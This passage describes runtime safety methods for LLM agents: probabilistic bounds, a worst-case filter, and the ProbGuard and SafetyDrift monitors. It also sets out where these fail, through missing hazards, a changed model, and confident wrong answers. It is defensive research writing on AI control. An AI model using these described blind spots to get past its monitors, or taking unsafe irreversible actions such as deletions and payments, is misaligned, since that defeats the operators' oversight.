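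A low bound therefore depends mostly on knowing that certain calls can't cause harm. Engineers supply this knowledge as a list of possible results for each call, and the guarantee fails if the list leaves one out. The chosen facts must also satisfy the Markov property. If earlier events can change the probabilities in a state by up to η in total, the bound rises by as much as Tη/2 over T steps. For 20 steps and η = 0.01, the increase is at most 0.1.

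In a simulated file system, seven controllers, six of them built on language models, had no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes with Baheri and Wei's filter. By itself, this result only rules out, with 95% confidence, an average failure rate above about 0.3%. A more interesting test involved a hazard missing from the logs. A simpler method that trusted the recorded frequencies certified the system as safe, but the system then failed. With the filter, it remained safe.

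Another approach learns a chain that describes the agent and its surroundings together. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) did this for simulated driving and household tasks. Experts choose the facts that describe each state and define which states are unsafe. While the agent runs, the software computes the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. In the household tasks, prompting the agent again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses a similar chain and solves its equations without a separate model checker, so each prediction takes less than a microsecond.

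Both give estimates only for the agent that produced the logs. A new language model may behave differently, so engineers would have to record new runs and learn the chain again. The filter avoids this by assuming the worst about the agent, but it also restricts agents that would never have caused harm.

All of these methods depend on facts that software can read reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives examples such as whether a user has logged in, whether personal data is exposed and whether the agent has exceeded its budget. These facts are enough to prevent many irreversible actions, including deletions and payments. They don't help if the agent gives a confident wrong answer, because the model has no state that marks the answer as wrong.
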